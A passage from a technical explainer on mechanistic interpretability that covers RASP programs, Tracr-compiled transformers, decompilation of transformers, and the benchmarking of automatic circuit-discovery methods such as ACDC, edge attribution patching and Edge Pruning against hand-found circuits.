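reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

RASP also has `selector_width`, which counts how many positions each query selects. If every token selects the tokens identical to itself, the counts for "hello" are [1, 1, 2, 2, 1].

RASP leaves out operations that a transformer can't perform. A program can't loop until some condition holds, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Whether one position selects another can depend only on the values at those two positions, as in a real attention head. A RASP program therefore gives an upper limit on the layers and heads that a task needs. Weiss and colleagues wrote a program that counts, for each token, how many different tokens occur equally often, which needs two layers and three heads. They then trained a transformer with two layers of two heads to give correct answers and to attend where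 the program does, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Training can therefore reach the written solution with guidance, but the experiment doesn't show that it would do so without guidance.

### Compiling a program by hand

Lindner and colleagues' main example computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
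```

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions averaged | 1 | 1 and 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The first line needs an MLP. Each token's embedding has a 1 in that token's dimension and zeros in the other tokens' dimensions, so a single neuron can read the "x" dimension and write the result to a new dimension, `is_x`.

The other two lines need an attention head. Each position also has its own dimension, so the matrix $W_{QK}$ can store the condition, with a 1 wherever the key's position is no later than the query's. A softmax over scores of 1 and 0 would give a selected token only $e \approx 2.7$ times as much attention as an unselected one, so Tracr multiplies the scores by 100. At "c", the first three tokens then have scores of 100 and the last has a score of 0, so the head gives almost exactly a third of its attention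 to each of the first three. $W_{OV}$ copies the average of `is_x`, which is 1/3, into the `frac_prevs` dimension.

A RASP query may select no tokens, but softmax attention weights always sum to one. Tracr handles this by requiring a marker at the start of every input and giving it an attention score of 50. The marker gets almost no attention when the query selects another token, and almost all of it otherwise. Trained induction heads also attend to the start of the text when there is no match.

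The marker makes counting possible too. For `selector_width`, Tracr gives the marker the same score as a selected token and has the head read a 1 from the marker and a 0 from everything else. If the query selects $w$ tokens, the head's output is

$$x = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

and an MLP recovers the count as $w = 1/x - 1$. For an "l" in "hello", the head outputs 1/3 and the MLP turns this into 2.

### From program to weights

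Tracr automates this work in six steps:

1. It turns the program into a graph with a node for each operation.
2. It lists the values that each variable could take. The list is finite because the vocabulary and the maximum input length are fixed.
3. It translates each node separately, using a library of hand-designed MLP and attention blocks.
4. It assigns the blocks to layers so that every block comes after the ones it depends on. The method is a rule of thumb, and the model is sometimes deeper than necessary.
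5. It gives each variable its own part of the residual stream and connects the blocks.
6. It merges blocks that can run in parallel and splits $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ into the usual query, key, value and output matrices.

The compiled `frac_prevs` model has two layers, each with attention followed by an MLP. The program needs an MLP first and attention second, so the first attention layer and the last MLP do nothing. The residual stream has 14 dimensions, and no two variables share one. Twelve dimensions hold the input, including the start marker and a constant 1, and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

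The programmer has to choose whether to represent each variable as categorical or numerical. A categorical variable has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value. A numerical variable is stored as the size of the component along a single dimension. Tracr needs categorical keys and queries because its heads look up matches in a table, but it needs numerical values to compute averages. The average of the numbers 1 and 3 is 2, but averaging their categorical codes puts 0.5 in the dimension for 1 and 0.5 in the dimension for 3, which isn't the code for any number. A head can therefore copy a categorical value only if it attends to a single token.

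Tracr also forbids combining two conditions in a single `select`, which RASP allows. Lindner and colleagues explain that adding the score tables for two conditions gives 2 where both hold, 1 where one holds and 0 where neither does. This works for "and" if the start marker has a score of 1.5, because only tokens that meet both conditions beat it. For "or", tokens with scores of 1 and 2 should get equal attention, but the scores are multiplied by 100 before the softmax, which then gives nearly all the attention to any 2s. They proved that no choice of scores solves this in general when the conditions use separate variables. The programmer can instead combine the two variables into one whose values are pairs and apply a single condition to it, but this multiplies the number of dimensions, so two variables with ten values each become one with a hundred.

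### Compressing a compiled model

Giving every variable its own dimensions rules out superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore compressed the residual stream from $D$ dimensions to $d$ to see which variables would end up sharing. They used one $D \times d$ matrix, $W$, to compress whatever a layer wrote, and its transpose to expand the stream again before the next layer read it. They froze all the other weights and trained $W$ to minimise

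$$\text{loss}\big(f(x), \hat f_W(x)\big) + \sum_{i} \big\|h_i(x) - \hat h_{W,i}(x)\big\|^2$$

averaged over inputs. Here $f$ is the compiled model's output, $h_i$ is the output of its layer $i$, and the hats mark the compressed model. The first term rewards the right answers, and the second rewards reaching them through the same intermediate results.

The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with six dimensions as with 14, and got worse below that. In a version compressed to eight dimensions, the variables that the program needs (`is_x`, `frac_prevs` and the input dimension for "x") mostly had separate dimensions. The model had dropped the input dimensions for "a", "b" and "c", which don't affect the answer. The position variables were in superposition, which agrees with Elhage and colleagues' toy model, since only one position variable is active at a time and sharing dimensions therefore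 causes little interference. The direction for `is_x` also partly overlapped with the input direction for "x", which carries essentially the same information. This pattern couldn't have appeared with independent features.

Their second program sorts a list of different numbers. For each number, it counts how many others are smaller to find its place in the sorted list, and a second attention layer moves it there. The compressed model sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's stayed at about 0.8. Lindner and colleagues traced the difference to the target position, which the compiled model represents as a category and the compressed model seemed to represent as a single number. Compression had therefore changed how the model worked, even though the training objective penalised such changes, and the original program no longer described the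 model exactly.

### How compiled weights differ from learned ones

Most of a compiled model's weights and activations are zero. Each variable lies along its own axis, so a researcher can read the computation directly from the residual stream. A variable keeps its dimensions in every layer, even if only one layer uses it. The model does a single task and has no layer normalisation. It gives a definite answer, whereas a language model's heads make some tokens more likely and others less likely.

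Some of these differences are easy to remove. For instance, rotating the residual stream would hide the labelled axes without changing the model's behaviour. But compiled models will always be simpler than language models, and an interpretability method could do well on them by relying on that simplicity. Lindner and colleagues therefore described success on compiled models as a minimum requirement for a method, not as full validation.

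Failure on a compiled model also doesn't show that a method is useless. Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) argued in *TracrBench* that any method able to interpret trained transformers should be able to interpret compiled ones too. This is plausible for a method that reports which heads matter, but Lindner and colleagues pointed out that a method might depend on some property that only trained models have.

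Testing a method properly takes many models, and RASP programs are slow to write, so Thurnherr and Scheurer tried to generate them with language models. GPT-4 Turbo, a 2024 model, was given 20 examples and five attempts at each task. It wrote correct RASP programs for 57 of 101 tasks, although it solved 96% of the tasks in Python. The researchers expected better models to have less difficulty. They wrote the missing programs by hand and published 121 programs with their compiled transformers. Most use between three and ten RASP operations, and the longest uses 43.

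### Training natural weights around a known circuit

In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) wanted models with a known circuit but weights like those of a trained network. They started from a compiled model and trained a new, larger transformer to do the same task with the same internal structure. They matched each head in the compiled model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer of the new one, and each MLP to an MLP. The new model has up to four heads per layer, while the compiled one usually has one or two, so some of the new model's heads have no role in the circuit.

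During training, the researchers swap the corresponding component in both models, much as in activation patching, and penalise the new model if its answer differs from the compiled model's. Earlier researchers had developed this method, called interchange intervention training, but it never tests the spare components. Suppose two spare heads contribute $x$ and $-x$ to the output. They cancel, so the model passes every test of the assigned components, but replacing only one of these heads changes the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the answer when they swap a spare component. They trained their main models until both kinds of swap gave the right answer every time on validation data.

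The resulting collection has 86 models. Eighty-five come from Tracr programs, including 59 from TracrBench, and the other implements a simplified version of the John-and-Mary circuit. In the example that Gupta and colleagues plotted, the new model's weights had nearly the same distribution as those of an ordinarily trained model. When the researchers removed the components that an automatic search had rejected, the new models also behaved more like ordinarily trained ones than the compiled models did.

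The circuits aren't perfectly clean. Replacing spare components with their averages had no effect, but replacing them with zeros did. This would be expected if the spare components supplied a constant, because training penalised only changes in their contribution. The models are also still very small and each performs a single task, so results on them may not predict how a method performs on a language model. Researchers continue to use them. For example, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a 2026 study of when two networks share an interpretation, compiles RASP programs and retrains them in this way.

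### Programs that exist and programs that training finds

Tracr shows that some set of weights can run a program, but not that training would find those weights. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) presents a second compiler, built to study this difference. Its programs can contain loops, which it implements by reusing the same layer's weights. For example, one program finds whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd number of 1s. Each position waits until the position to its left has finished, then combines that result with its own digit. On [1, 0, 1], two passes through the layer give [1, 1, 0], and the final 0 means the number of 1s is even.

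ALTA also makes smaller MLPs than Tracr, which builds a lookup table with an entry for every combination of input values. To check whether five letters form a word in a given list, Tracr's table would need $26^5$ entries, or almost 12 million. ALTA stores a list of rules instead, and needs only one for each word. Shaw and colleagues found that transformers sometimes failed to learn an algorithm that ALTA could compile. Training them on the program's intermediate steps as well as its answers fixed some of these failures. The remaining failures pointed to limits in the architecture, such as how it represents positions.

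In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) used training to find the program instead of writing it by hand. They restricted a transformer so that its weights would always translate into readable code. Each variable has its own dimensions, each head reads one variable each for its query, key and value, and each MLP acts as a lookup table. Training starts with mixtures of the possible choices and gradually narrows each mixture to a single choice. Researchers can then convert the model into a Python program that behaves identically and step through it with an ordinary debugger.

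The method learned an induction head on a small task with alternating letters and numbers, where the right answer after "a1b2b2a" is 1. The program made no mistakes on the test data. Programs for five of seven algorithmic tasks scored above 99%, but the programs were often longer and stranger than a person's would be. A program for sorting ran to about 300 lines and used rules such as looking for a 1 near the start of the output and a 4 later on. Friedman and colleagues thought training was the main problem, since they could write perfect programs by hand for many tasks on which the learned ones fell short.

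*What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) found that the scores had also overstated the programs' performance. Earlier tests had counted each output token separately, so a program could score well while getting few complete answers right.

| Task | Tokens correct | Complete answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| Counting how often each value occurs | 100% | 100% |
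| Checking two kinds of bracket | 99.4% | 95.8% |
| Ranking values by frequency | 82.9% | 16.5% |
| Addition | 75.1% | 2.7% |

Even the counting program with a perfect test score answered 6 instead of 7 at every position when given seven 4s. Its code showed that it had counted to seven correctly, but it had no label for seven because that answer never occurred in the training data. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new models, which were all correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values. Checking every input gives much stronger evidence than a test score, but it is possible only because the set of inputs is so small.

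The ranking program was harder to explain. On one input it listed 4 twice, and Lee and colleagues traced the mistake to a head that had counted the 4s correctly. The count lowered the score of the right answer, 3, by 8.6 and the score of 4 by only 1.4. They could explain this mistake from the code, but they couldn't recover the whole ranking algorithm.

### From weights back to programs

A compiler can also generate training data for a network that recovers programs from compiled weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines, compiled them, and trained a transformer to predict each program from its weights. On new programs, the transformer reproduced the exact code 26% of the time, and 73% of its outputs behaved the same as the original. The 73% is the fairer figure, because the same program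 can often be written several ways in RASP. The task may have been easier than that figure suggests, though, since about 60% of the random programs in a sample behaved the same as at least one other program in the data.

The decompiler had about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it could decompile, and it was trained only on the sparse, orderly weights that Tracr produces. Thurnherr and Riesen didn't expect it to work on trained models. They also found that a person might need several minutes to understand even one of these short programs.

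In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) decompiled small transformers with ordinary architectures and training into short programs. They first translated the whole model into a dialect of RASP that uses softmax attention. This translation is exact if a linear operation can replace layer normalisation, but it is useless to a reader because it has a separate variable for every path through the model. For one four-layer model that finds the most frequent letter in a string, the program would have over 16 million lines. They then removed every part that didn't affect the output and, where they could, replaced learned matrices with simple rules such as "the key equals the query". This reduced the program for the most-frequent-letter model to three lines. They counted a decompilation as successful if the short program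 gave the same answer as the model on at least 90% of inputs.

*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, a 2023 study, proposed that transformers learn to handle inputs longer than those in training when the task has a short program in a restricted version of RASP. To test this, Huang and colleagues trained models on inputs of up to about 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. Models for eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks still worked on the longer inputs, and the method could decompile these models but not the ones that failed. On formal languages, such as strings of balanced brackets, it could decompile nine of the 14 models that worked on longer inputs and none of the three that didn't.

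One of the programs, which copies strings with no repeated tokens, is the two-head induction circuit. The method found this circuit without being given a description of it. The result is good evidence that some trained transformers contain short programs. The method's failures are harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models in those cases rely on tangled rules of thumb, but the method can also miss a simple program, for example when a model's layer normalisation isn't close to linear.

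### Describing a language model's heads as programs

Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026), in *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, applied a looser version of the idea to language models. They recorded each head's attention patterns on simple children's stories, showed the strongest patterns to Claude Sonnet 4, and asked it to write a Python function that would predict the head's pattern from the text alone. Claude could revise each function once after seeing its best and worst predictions. This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in GPT-2 small, BERT and two Llama-type models, at a cost of about $150.

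To score a program, Hayes and colleagues compared its predicted attention weights $\hat A$ with the real weights $A$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij}, \hat A_{ij})}$$

Matching each head with the best program in the whole collection gave an average score of 69% for GPT-2 small and 79% for the larger Llama model. A very simple program can reach scores this high. For example, if a head always puts 80% of its attention on the first token, a program that puts 100% there scores $0.8/1.2$, or 67%. Many of GPT-2's heads attend mostly to the first token, and programs for that behaviour fitted a substantial share of them. For nearly 96% of GPT-2's heads, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head.

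Hayes and colleagues therefore also replaced heads' attention patterns in the models with the programs' patterns, starting with the heads that the programs fit best. Replacing a quarter of the heads this way raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by as little as 16%. Programs of the wrong type raised it by more than 1,000% before a tenth of the heads had been replaced. In TinyLlama, however, deleting heads did no more harm than using the programs for about the first quarter of the heads, and the programs had a clear advantage only after that. The heads that were easiest to describe evidently contributed little in that model.

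A replaced head also keeps its original value and output weights, which determine what it copies from the positions it attends to. The program sets only the attention pattern, so for an induction head, such a program could describe the matching but not the copying.

### RASP as an exercise

Writing RASP is a good way to learn what attention can do. A beginner who tries to count tokens learns that a head can only average, and one who tries to sort a list has to work out which information must move first. Each step that needs an earlier result must come after it, so the number of layers depends on the program's steps. Rush and Weiss's blog post *Thinking Like Transformers*, which shares its title with the original paper, teaches the language through a series of puzzles in Python. Calvin University's *Programming with Self-Attention* adapts their post into a course notebook, and GDR LIFT's *Thinking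 Like Transformers* (2025) is a practical session that uses the original language.

With Tracr, a learner can write a program, predict which layer will compute each variable, then compile the program and check the prediction by looking for the variable in the residual stream. Learners can also practise patching on compiled models, where they know what result to expect. In the `frac_prevs` model, replacing `is_x` at one position should change the answer there and at every later position. If it doesn't, the mistake is in the learner's code.

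Learners have much less to discover in a compiled model than in a trained one, though, because they already know the algorithm, every dimension has a label, and no head has a second function like the one that made the docstring circuit interesting. Compiled models also give no practice in choosing a task or deciding when an explanation is good enough, which make up much of real research.

A harder version of the exercise needs two people. One writes a program, compiles it, rotates the residual stream and passes on only the weights, and the other works out what the model does. The compressed sorting model would make a good second round because it handles one variable differently from the original program, so an answer that matches the program exactly would be wrong about that variable.

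## The same circuits as test cases for automatic circuit discovery

Researchers found the greater-than and docstring circuits by patching one component after another and deciding what to try next. This was slow, so several groups have tried to automate the search. To check whether an algorithm finds the right components, they needed circuits that were already known. They used the greater-than circuit, the docstring circuit and two Tracr programs as reference circuits, and also tested on induction, though without a reference circuit. Toy models of superposition have no heads or MLP layers for such an algorithm to search.

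The algorithms treat a transformer as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, with an edge from each node to every later one. This gives 305 edges for the two-layer induction model, 1,377 for the docstring model and about 32,000 for GPT-2 small. To remove an edge, the algorithms replace only the activation passed along that edge with its value from a corrupted prompt.

### ACDC step by step

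Conmy and colleagues divided circuit research into three steps. A researcher chooses a behaviour and a way to score it, decides how finely to divide the model, and then patches repeatedly until only the important connections are left. Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the third step:

1. Start with the whole graph and choose a threshold, $\tau$.
2. Begin at the output and work backwards through the layers.
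3. At each node, remove one incoming edge and run the model.
4. If the output has moved away from the full model's by less than $\tau$, leave the edge out for good. Otherwise, put it back.
5. Repeat until every edge has had its turn.

The usual measure of distance is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they separate. If $G$ is the full model, $H$ is what remains of the graph and $p(y)$ is the probability of token $y$, then

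$$D(G\,\|\,H) = \sum_y p_G(y)\,\log\frac{p_G(y)}{p_H(y)}$$

and ACDC deletes an edge when $D(G\,\|\,H_{\text{without edge}}) - D(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$. Suppose $\tau = 0.01$ and the distance so far is 0.050. An edge whose removal raises it to 0.053 goes, and one that would raise it to 0.090 stays. The threshold sets the size of the result. On the docstring task, ACDC kept 258 edges with $\tau = 0.005$ and 34 with $\tau = 0.095$.

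Because ACDC never reconsiders a deletion, the order in which it tests edges can matter. If two heads back each other up, removing the first changes nothing, so ACDC deletes its edge. The second head then has no backup, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit makes the second head look essential and omits the first. Conmy and colleagues saw the order affect their results in one case, the induction task.

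### What ACDC recovered

The best-known result comes from the greater-than task. ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they included all five of its component types. But that circuit has 262 edges in Conmy and colleagues' version, so ACDC missed about three-quarters of it.

A good result at one threshold also reveals little about how a method performs at others. To compare methods across thresholds, Conmy and colleagues plotted the share of the key's edges that a method found against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under this curve, or AUC, is 1 for a method that separates the two groups perfectly and about 0.5 for guessing. With the probability difference, the score used in the 68-edge run, ACDC's AUC on greater-than was only 0.461. They joined the points on the curve pessimistically,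 which lowers the figure. With the KL divergence, the AUC was 0.853.

The choice of ablation mattered even more for the two Tracr programs, `frac_prevs` and the one that reverses a list.

| Task | ACDC's AUC, corrupted activations | ACDC's AUC, zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.906 |
| Greater-than | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| Tracr, fraction of "x" | 0.679 | 1.000 |
| Tracr, reversing a list | 0.200 | 1.000 |

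The first two rows use the KL divergence, while the Tracr rows use the squared error of the output because those models don't produce probabilities. ACDC recovered both compiled circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros, but did very badly on one of them when it replaced activations with those from another input. Testing only one kind of ablation would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the algorithm.

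Tests with corrupted inputs can miss parts of a compiled circuit, for example components that use only positions. A shuffled list has the same positions as the original, so such a component gives the same output on both, and swapping one output for the other changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues had to randomise the position embeddings in the corrupted inputs before ACDC could find these components.

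On the docstring task, they could compare ACDC's circuits with the hand-found one in more detail.

| Circuit | Edges | KL divergence from the full model | Average logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Eight hand-found heads, all their connections | 464 | 0.83 | −0.62 |
| Hand-found connections only | 37 | 1.1 | −1.6 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.095$ | 34 | 1.2 | −1.7 |
| ACDC, $\tau = 0.005$ | 258 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
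| ACDC, using logit difference | 98 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

The 34-edge circuit is very close to the hand-found one. It contains five of the eight heads, plus head 1.0, which Heimersheim and Janiak added later to improve their circuit's accuracy without knowing how it connected to the rest. The 98-edge circuit does better than the eight hand-found heads on both scores, with about a fifth of the edges.

The induction circuit had no agreed list of edges, so Conmy and colleagues looked at how small a circuit could be while staying close to the full model. They used web text that contained repeated pairs of tokens and measured the output only where the second token of a pair was repeated. ACDC did slightly better than two older pruning methods on circuits with more than 20 edges, and its smallest circuits contained the previous-token head and both induction heads. They also ran the methods on a copy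 of the model with scrambled weights, which has no induction circuit. The older methods sometimes improved their scores on this copy too, which suggests that they can produce a circuit where none exists.

### Attribution patching

ACDC has to run the model at least once for every edge. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all the patches from a few runs. It uses the gradient, which tells how fast the score changes as an activation changes. If an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the normal prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in the score $L$ is

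$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}$$

Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies every gradient. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) applied this approach to edges, ranked them by the size of their estimated effect and kept the top ones. They called the method edge attribution patching (EAP). EAP had the highest AUC on two of the three known circuits tested (John-and-Mary, docstring and greater-than), and ACDC had the highest on the third.

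This is odd, because EAP only approximates the patching that ACDC does exactly, and the approximation is poor. The docstring model is small enough that Syed and colleagues could patch every edge and compare the results with EAP's estimates. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and were typically about twice too large, with the worst errors on edges from the embeddings. Apparently a method can rank edges well enough to match an answer key without measuring any of their effects accurately. Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges worked better on the docstring task than EAP alone.

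EAP's gradient estimate fails completely where the score is flat. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays level. If the activation is 3 on the normal prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, real patching lowers the score by 1. But the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP gives the edge no importance. With KL divergence as the score, the gradient is zero for every edge, because the divergence is at its minimum when nothing has been patched.

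Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, fixed this by averaging gradients along the way from the corrupted prompt to the normal one. Their method, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), blends the token embeddings of the two prompts, $z'$ and $z$, in $m$ steps:

$$\Delta L \approx (e_{\text{corr}} - e_{\text{clean}})^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_e L\Big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\Big)$$

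In the example, if the activation moves evenly with the blend, five steps put it at 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 1 at the first step and zero at the rest, which gives an estimated fall of 0.6. More steps would bring the estimate closer to 1. In practice, five steps were enough, and averaging the gradients on the two original prompts did about as well on five of six tasks.

On greater-than, EAP-IG's small circuits scored about 0.1 higher on faithfulness than EAP's, where 1 means full recovery of the model's performance. On the John-and-Mary task, neither method got above about 0.6, while circuits chosen by actual patching soon passed 0.8, so the gradient-based methods still missed something there.

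### Edge Pruning

A third approach trains the circuit. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, froze the model's weights and gave each edge an adjustable number $z$ between 0 and 1. The later component receives a mixture of the normal activation $y$ and the corrupted activation $\tilde y$:

$$z\,y + (1-z)\,\tilde y$$

Training adjusts all the numbers together to keep the output close to the full model's while pushing most of the numbers towards zero. At the end, each number is rounded to 0 or 1. Unlike EAP, this method accounts for how edges affect one another.

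Bhaskar and colleagues found that Edge Pruning's circuits for greater-than were considerably more faithful than ACDC's or EAP's, especially when few edges remained. Edge Pruning also recovered both Tracr circuits perfectly, again with zeros as the replacement. They tested the circuits on thousands of prompts that the algorithms had not seen, whereas earlier papers had scored circuits on the same prompts used to find them.

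On 200 John-and-Mary prompts, EAP took 21 seconds, Edge Pruning 46 minutes and ACDC more than five hours to find circuits of similar size. EAP's circuit was by far the least faithful, and Edge Pruning's was the most faithful. Edge Pruning also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model more than 100 times the size of GPT-2 small, where it reduced 3.9 million edges to about 1,000. This required 32 high-end GPUs. Nobody has explained what most of the remaining edges do.

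Edge Pruning found about equally faithful circuits for the same task when run with different random seeds, but two such circuits typically shared only 50% to 70% of their combined edges. If several different circuits perform the task equally well, one list of edges can't be the only correct answer.

### Grading against a human's circuit

Using a hand-found circuit as an answer key assumes that the circuit is correct and complete. Neither the greater-than nor the docstring circuit meets that standard, so the researchers who made the keys had to fill gaps. Hanna, Liu and Variengien never determined how the greater-than heads find the start year. Connections to those heads' queries would have made up more than half of the key's edges if all possible ones were included, so Conmy and colleagues compromised by including only those from early MLP layers. If an algorithm disagrees with the key about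 those edges, the key may be wrong.

For the docstring circuit, the edge list leaves out two of the eight heads, 0.2 and 0.4, because their outputs don't matter to the comparison between normal and corrupted prompts. The hand-made explanation needs both heads, but an algorithm that included either would score lower. The AutoCircuit library has two versions of the reference circuit: one keeps all the connections of chosen heads, and the other keeps only listed edges. The code for the first version includes a comment that one position for head 0.2 is missing "for some reason".

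Using these circuits as answer keys is also circular, because people found them by patching, often with the same corrupted prompts that the algorithms use. If patching misses a component, the key and the algorithm may both leave it out, and their agreement will look like success. If the algorithm finds a component that people overlooked, that component counts as a mistake. Edge Pruning had a slightly lower AUC than ACDC when scored against the hand-found greater-than circuit, although its circuits matched the model better. Automation is meant for studying behaviours that nobody has explained yet, and those have no answer key.

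High overlap doesn't guarantee a working circuit either. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested the smallest EAP circuits that contained at least 90% of the hand-found components. The greater-than circuit recovered 51% of the model's performance, and the John-and-Mary circuit recovered none. A single missing edge can cause this. In another task, matching verbs to subjects, EAP's circuits failed largely because they left out the connection from the input to the first MLP layer. They therefore recommend measuring faithfulness directly.

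### Grading by faithfulness

This removes the need for a key, but the score depends on how the researcher runs the test. Miller and colleagues list six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to ablate components, edges or whole paths, what to put in their place, which token positions to include, whether to destroy the right answer or restore it, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Heimersheim and Janiak patched whole heads and Hanna, Liu and Variengien patched paths, while ACDC patches edges. An algorithm that looks for the best circuit under one set of choices solves a slightly different problem from the people who made the key. Miller and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what they claim a circuit does and under which ablation, rather than recommending one correct set of choices.

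Besides the edited circuits described earlier, *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* tested whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits that an algorithm has found. Its researchers ran four search methods up to 30 times on each task, ranked the results by KL divergence on one set of prompts, and checked on new prompts how often each circuit gave the full model's answer. On greater-than, they instead checked whether the ending was above the start year. (Edge-SP is another method that trains a mask over edges.)

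| Circuit | Docstring | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-found | 34.0% | 99.7% |
| EAP, average | 27.9% | 95.8% |
| EAP-IG, average | 34.5% | 99.7% |
| ACDC, average | 36.0% | 98.7% |
| Edge-SP, average | 37.2% | 99.8% |

The docstring circuit found by hand agrees with the model only about a third of the time, and three of the four methods beat it on average, so low overlap with it is weak evidence against a method.

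Across these two tasks and two others in language models, the KL score ranked the worse circuit higher in 13% to 24% of pairs from the same method. Replacing activations with zeros made this error much more common. In a separate test on edited versions of the greater-than circuit, the error rate was 4% with activations from other prompts and 53% with zeros. The researchers attribute the errors to ablation changing the inputs of the remaining components, so that a circuit can score well because it tolerates the replacements. They took 100 wrongly ranked pairs and restored the normal signals on some connections outside the circuits. For 96 pairs they found a set of connections that reversed the ranking, though they allowed up to 50 attempts per pair and sometimes restored most of the outside connections.

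These results are less alarming than they look from the percentages. When activations were replaced with those from other prompts, the wrongly preferred edited circuit was usually only about one percentage point worse. The measure of which circuit is "better" also comes from running it with replaced activations, so it shares some of the weakness it is supposed to detect. The case against replacing activations with zeros in trained models is still strong, which is awkward because zeros produced the perfect results in the Tracr tests.

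### Formal tests on the answer keys

Shi and colleagues applied their three strict tests to the other circuits as well as the docstring circuit. In the table, equivalence tests whether the circuit and the model outperform each other equally often, and independence tests what the model retains without the circuit. Minimality tests for unnecessary edges. The researchers add a random path to the circuit and measure the effect of removing one of the path's edges. An edge in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no greater effect.

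| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr, both programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Greater-than | fail | fail | fail |
| John-and-Mary | fail | fail | fail |

The hard-coded circuits pass every test, which suggests that the tests work and that the answer keys from trained models are the problem. But the tests are strict, and a circuit that is consistently a little worse than the model will fail the equivalence test however well chosen its components are. The greater-than circuit, for example, recovers 89% of the model's performance. The null hypothesis in each test is also that the circuit is ideal, so a pass on a small sample is weaker evidence than a pass on a large one.

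Shi and colleagues also designed easier tests that compare a circuit with random ones, and the trained circuits did much better on these. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* used this kind of comparison to evaluate its own search method and found that its circuits were more faithful than random circuits of the same size. Every new method should pass this test, but it is an easy one. Shi and colleagues could also remove a fifth of the edges from two of the trained circuits with little effect, so the circuits used as answer keys include unnecessary edges as well as missing some necessary ones.

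### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

By 2025 researchers had many search methods but no agreed way to compare them. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, has one track for finding circuits and another for finding where a model represents a particular variable. In the first track, researchers submit circuits of several sizes, or a score for every component, and the benchmark measures the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size. A method can score well without reproducing a circuit that people found by hand, and it can't rely on one lucky threshold, as ACDC's 68-edge result did.

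Methods based on attribution and on trained masks did best in the circuit track. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that the version of EAP-IG that blends inputs has the highest average. In the other track, sparse autoencoder features were no better than the ordinary dimensions of the model's activations, and methods trained with labels beat both. An open competition built on the benchmark followed. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods worked well for circuits, as did filtering out components with unstable effects on the model. Some of that instability may come from the prompts. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites evidence that circuits for single John-and-Mary prompts fall into families, which suggests that a model handles different sentence templates somewhat differently.

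No later benchmark has clearly taken *MIB*'s place. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software library that provides thirteen search algorithms and six kinds of check through one interface and connects them to existing benchmarks. The October 2026 experiments in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* still used greater-than and docstring, along with ten InterpBench models, which were trained to follow known circuits.

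Some of these tasks are more useful than others for evaluating a new method. Failing to recover the two Tracr programs would be a bad sign, but ACDC and Edge Pruning already recover them perfectly, so success is only weak evidence in a new method's favor. InterpBench is a harder test with known mechanisms, yet EAP-IG's circuits already agree with its models on at least 99.7% of answers in all ten tasks. Greater-than also leaves little room for improvement, since three of the four methods in the table average within about one percentage point of the hand-found circuit, though a new method could still stand out there by using fewer edges.

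Docstring is no longer credible as an answer key, but it is useful for debugging a method because it is practical to actually patch every edge. Induction takes even less compute, and the scrambled copy of the model provides a control that the other tasks could also use. If a search method returns an equally convincing circuit in a network with scrambled weights, the method has a problem that no overlap score would reveal.

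## Which settings courses kept and which they dropped

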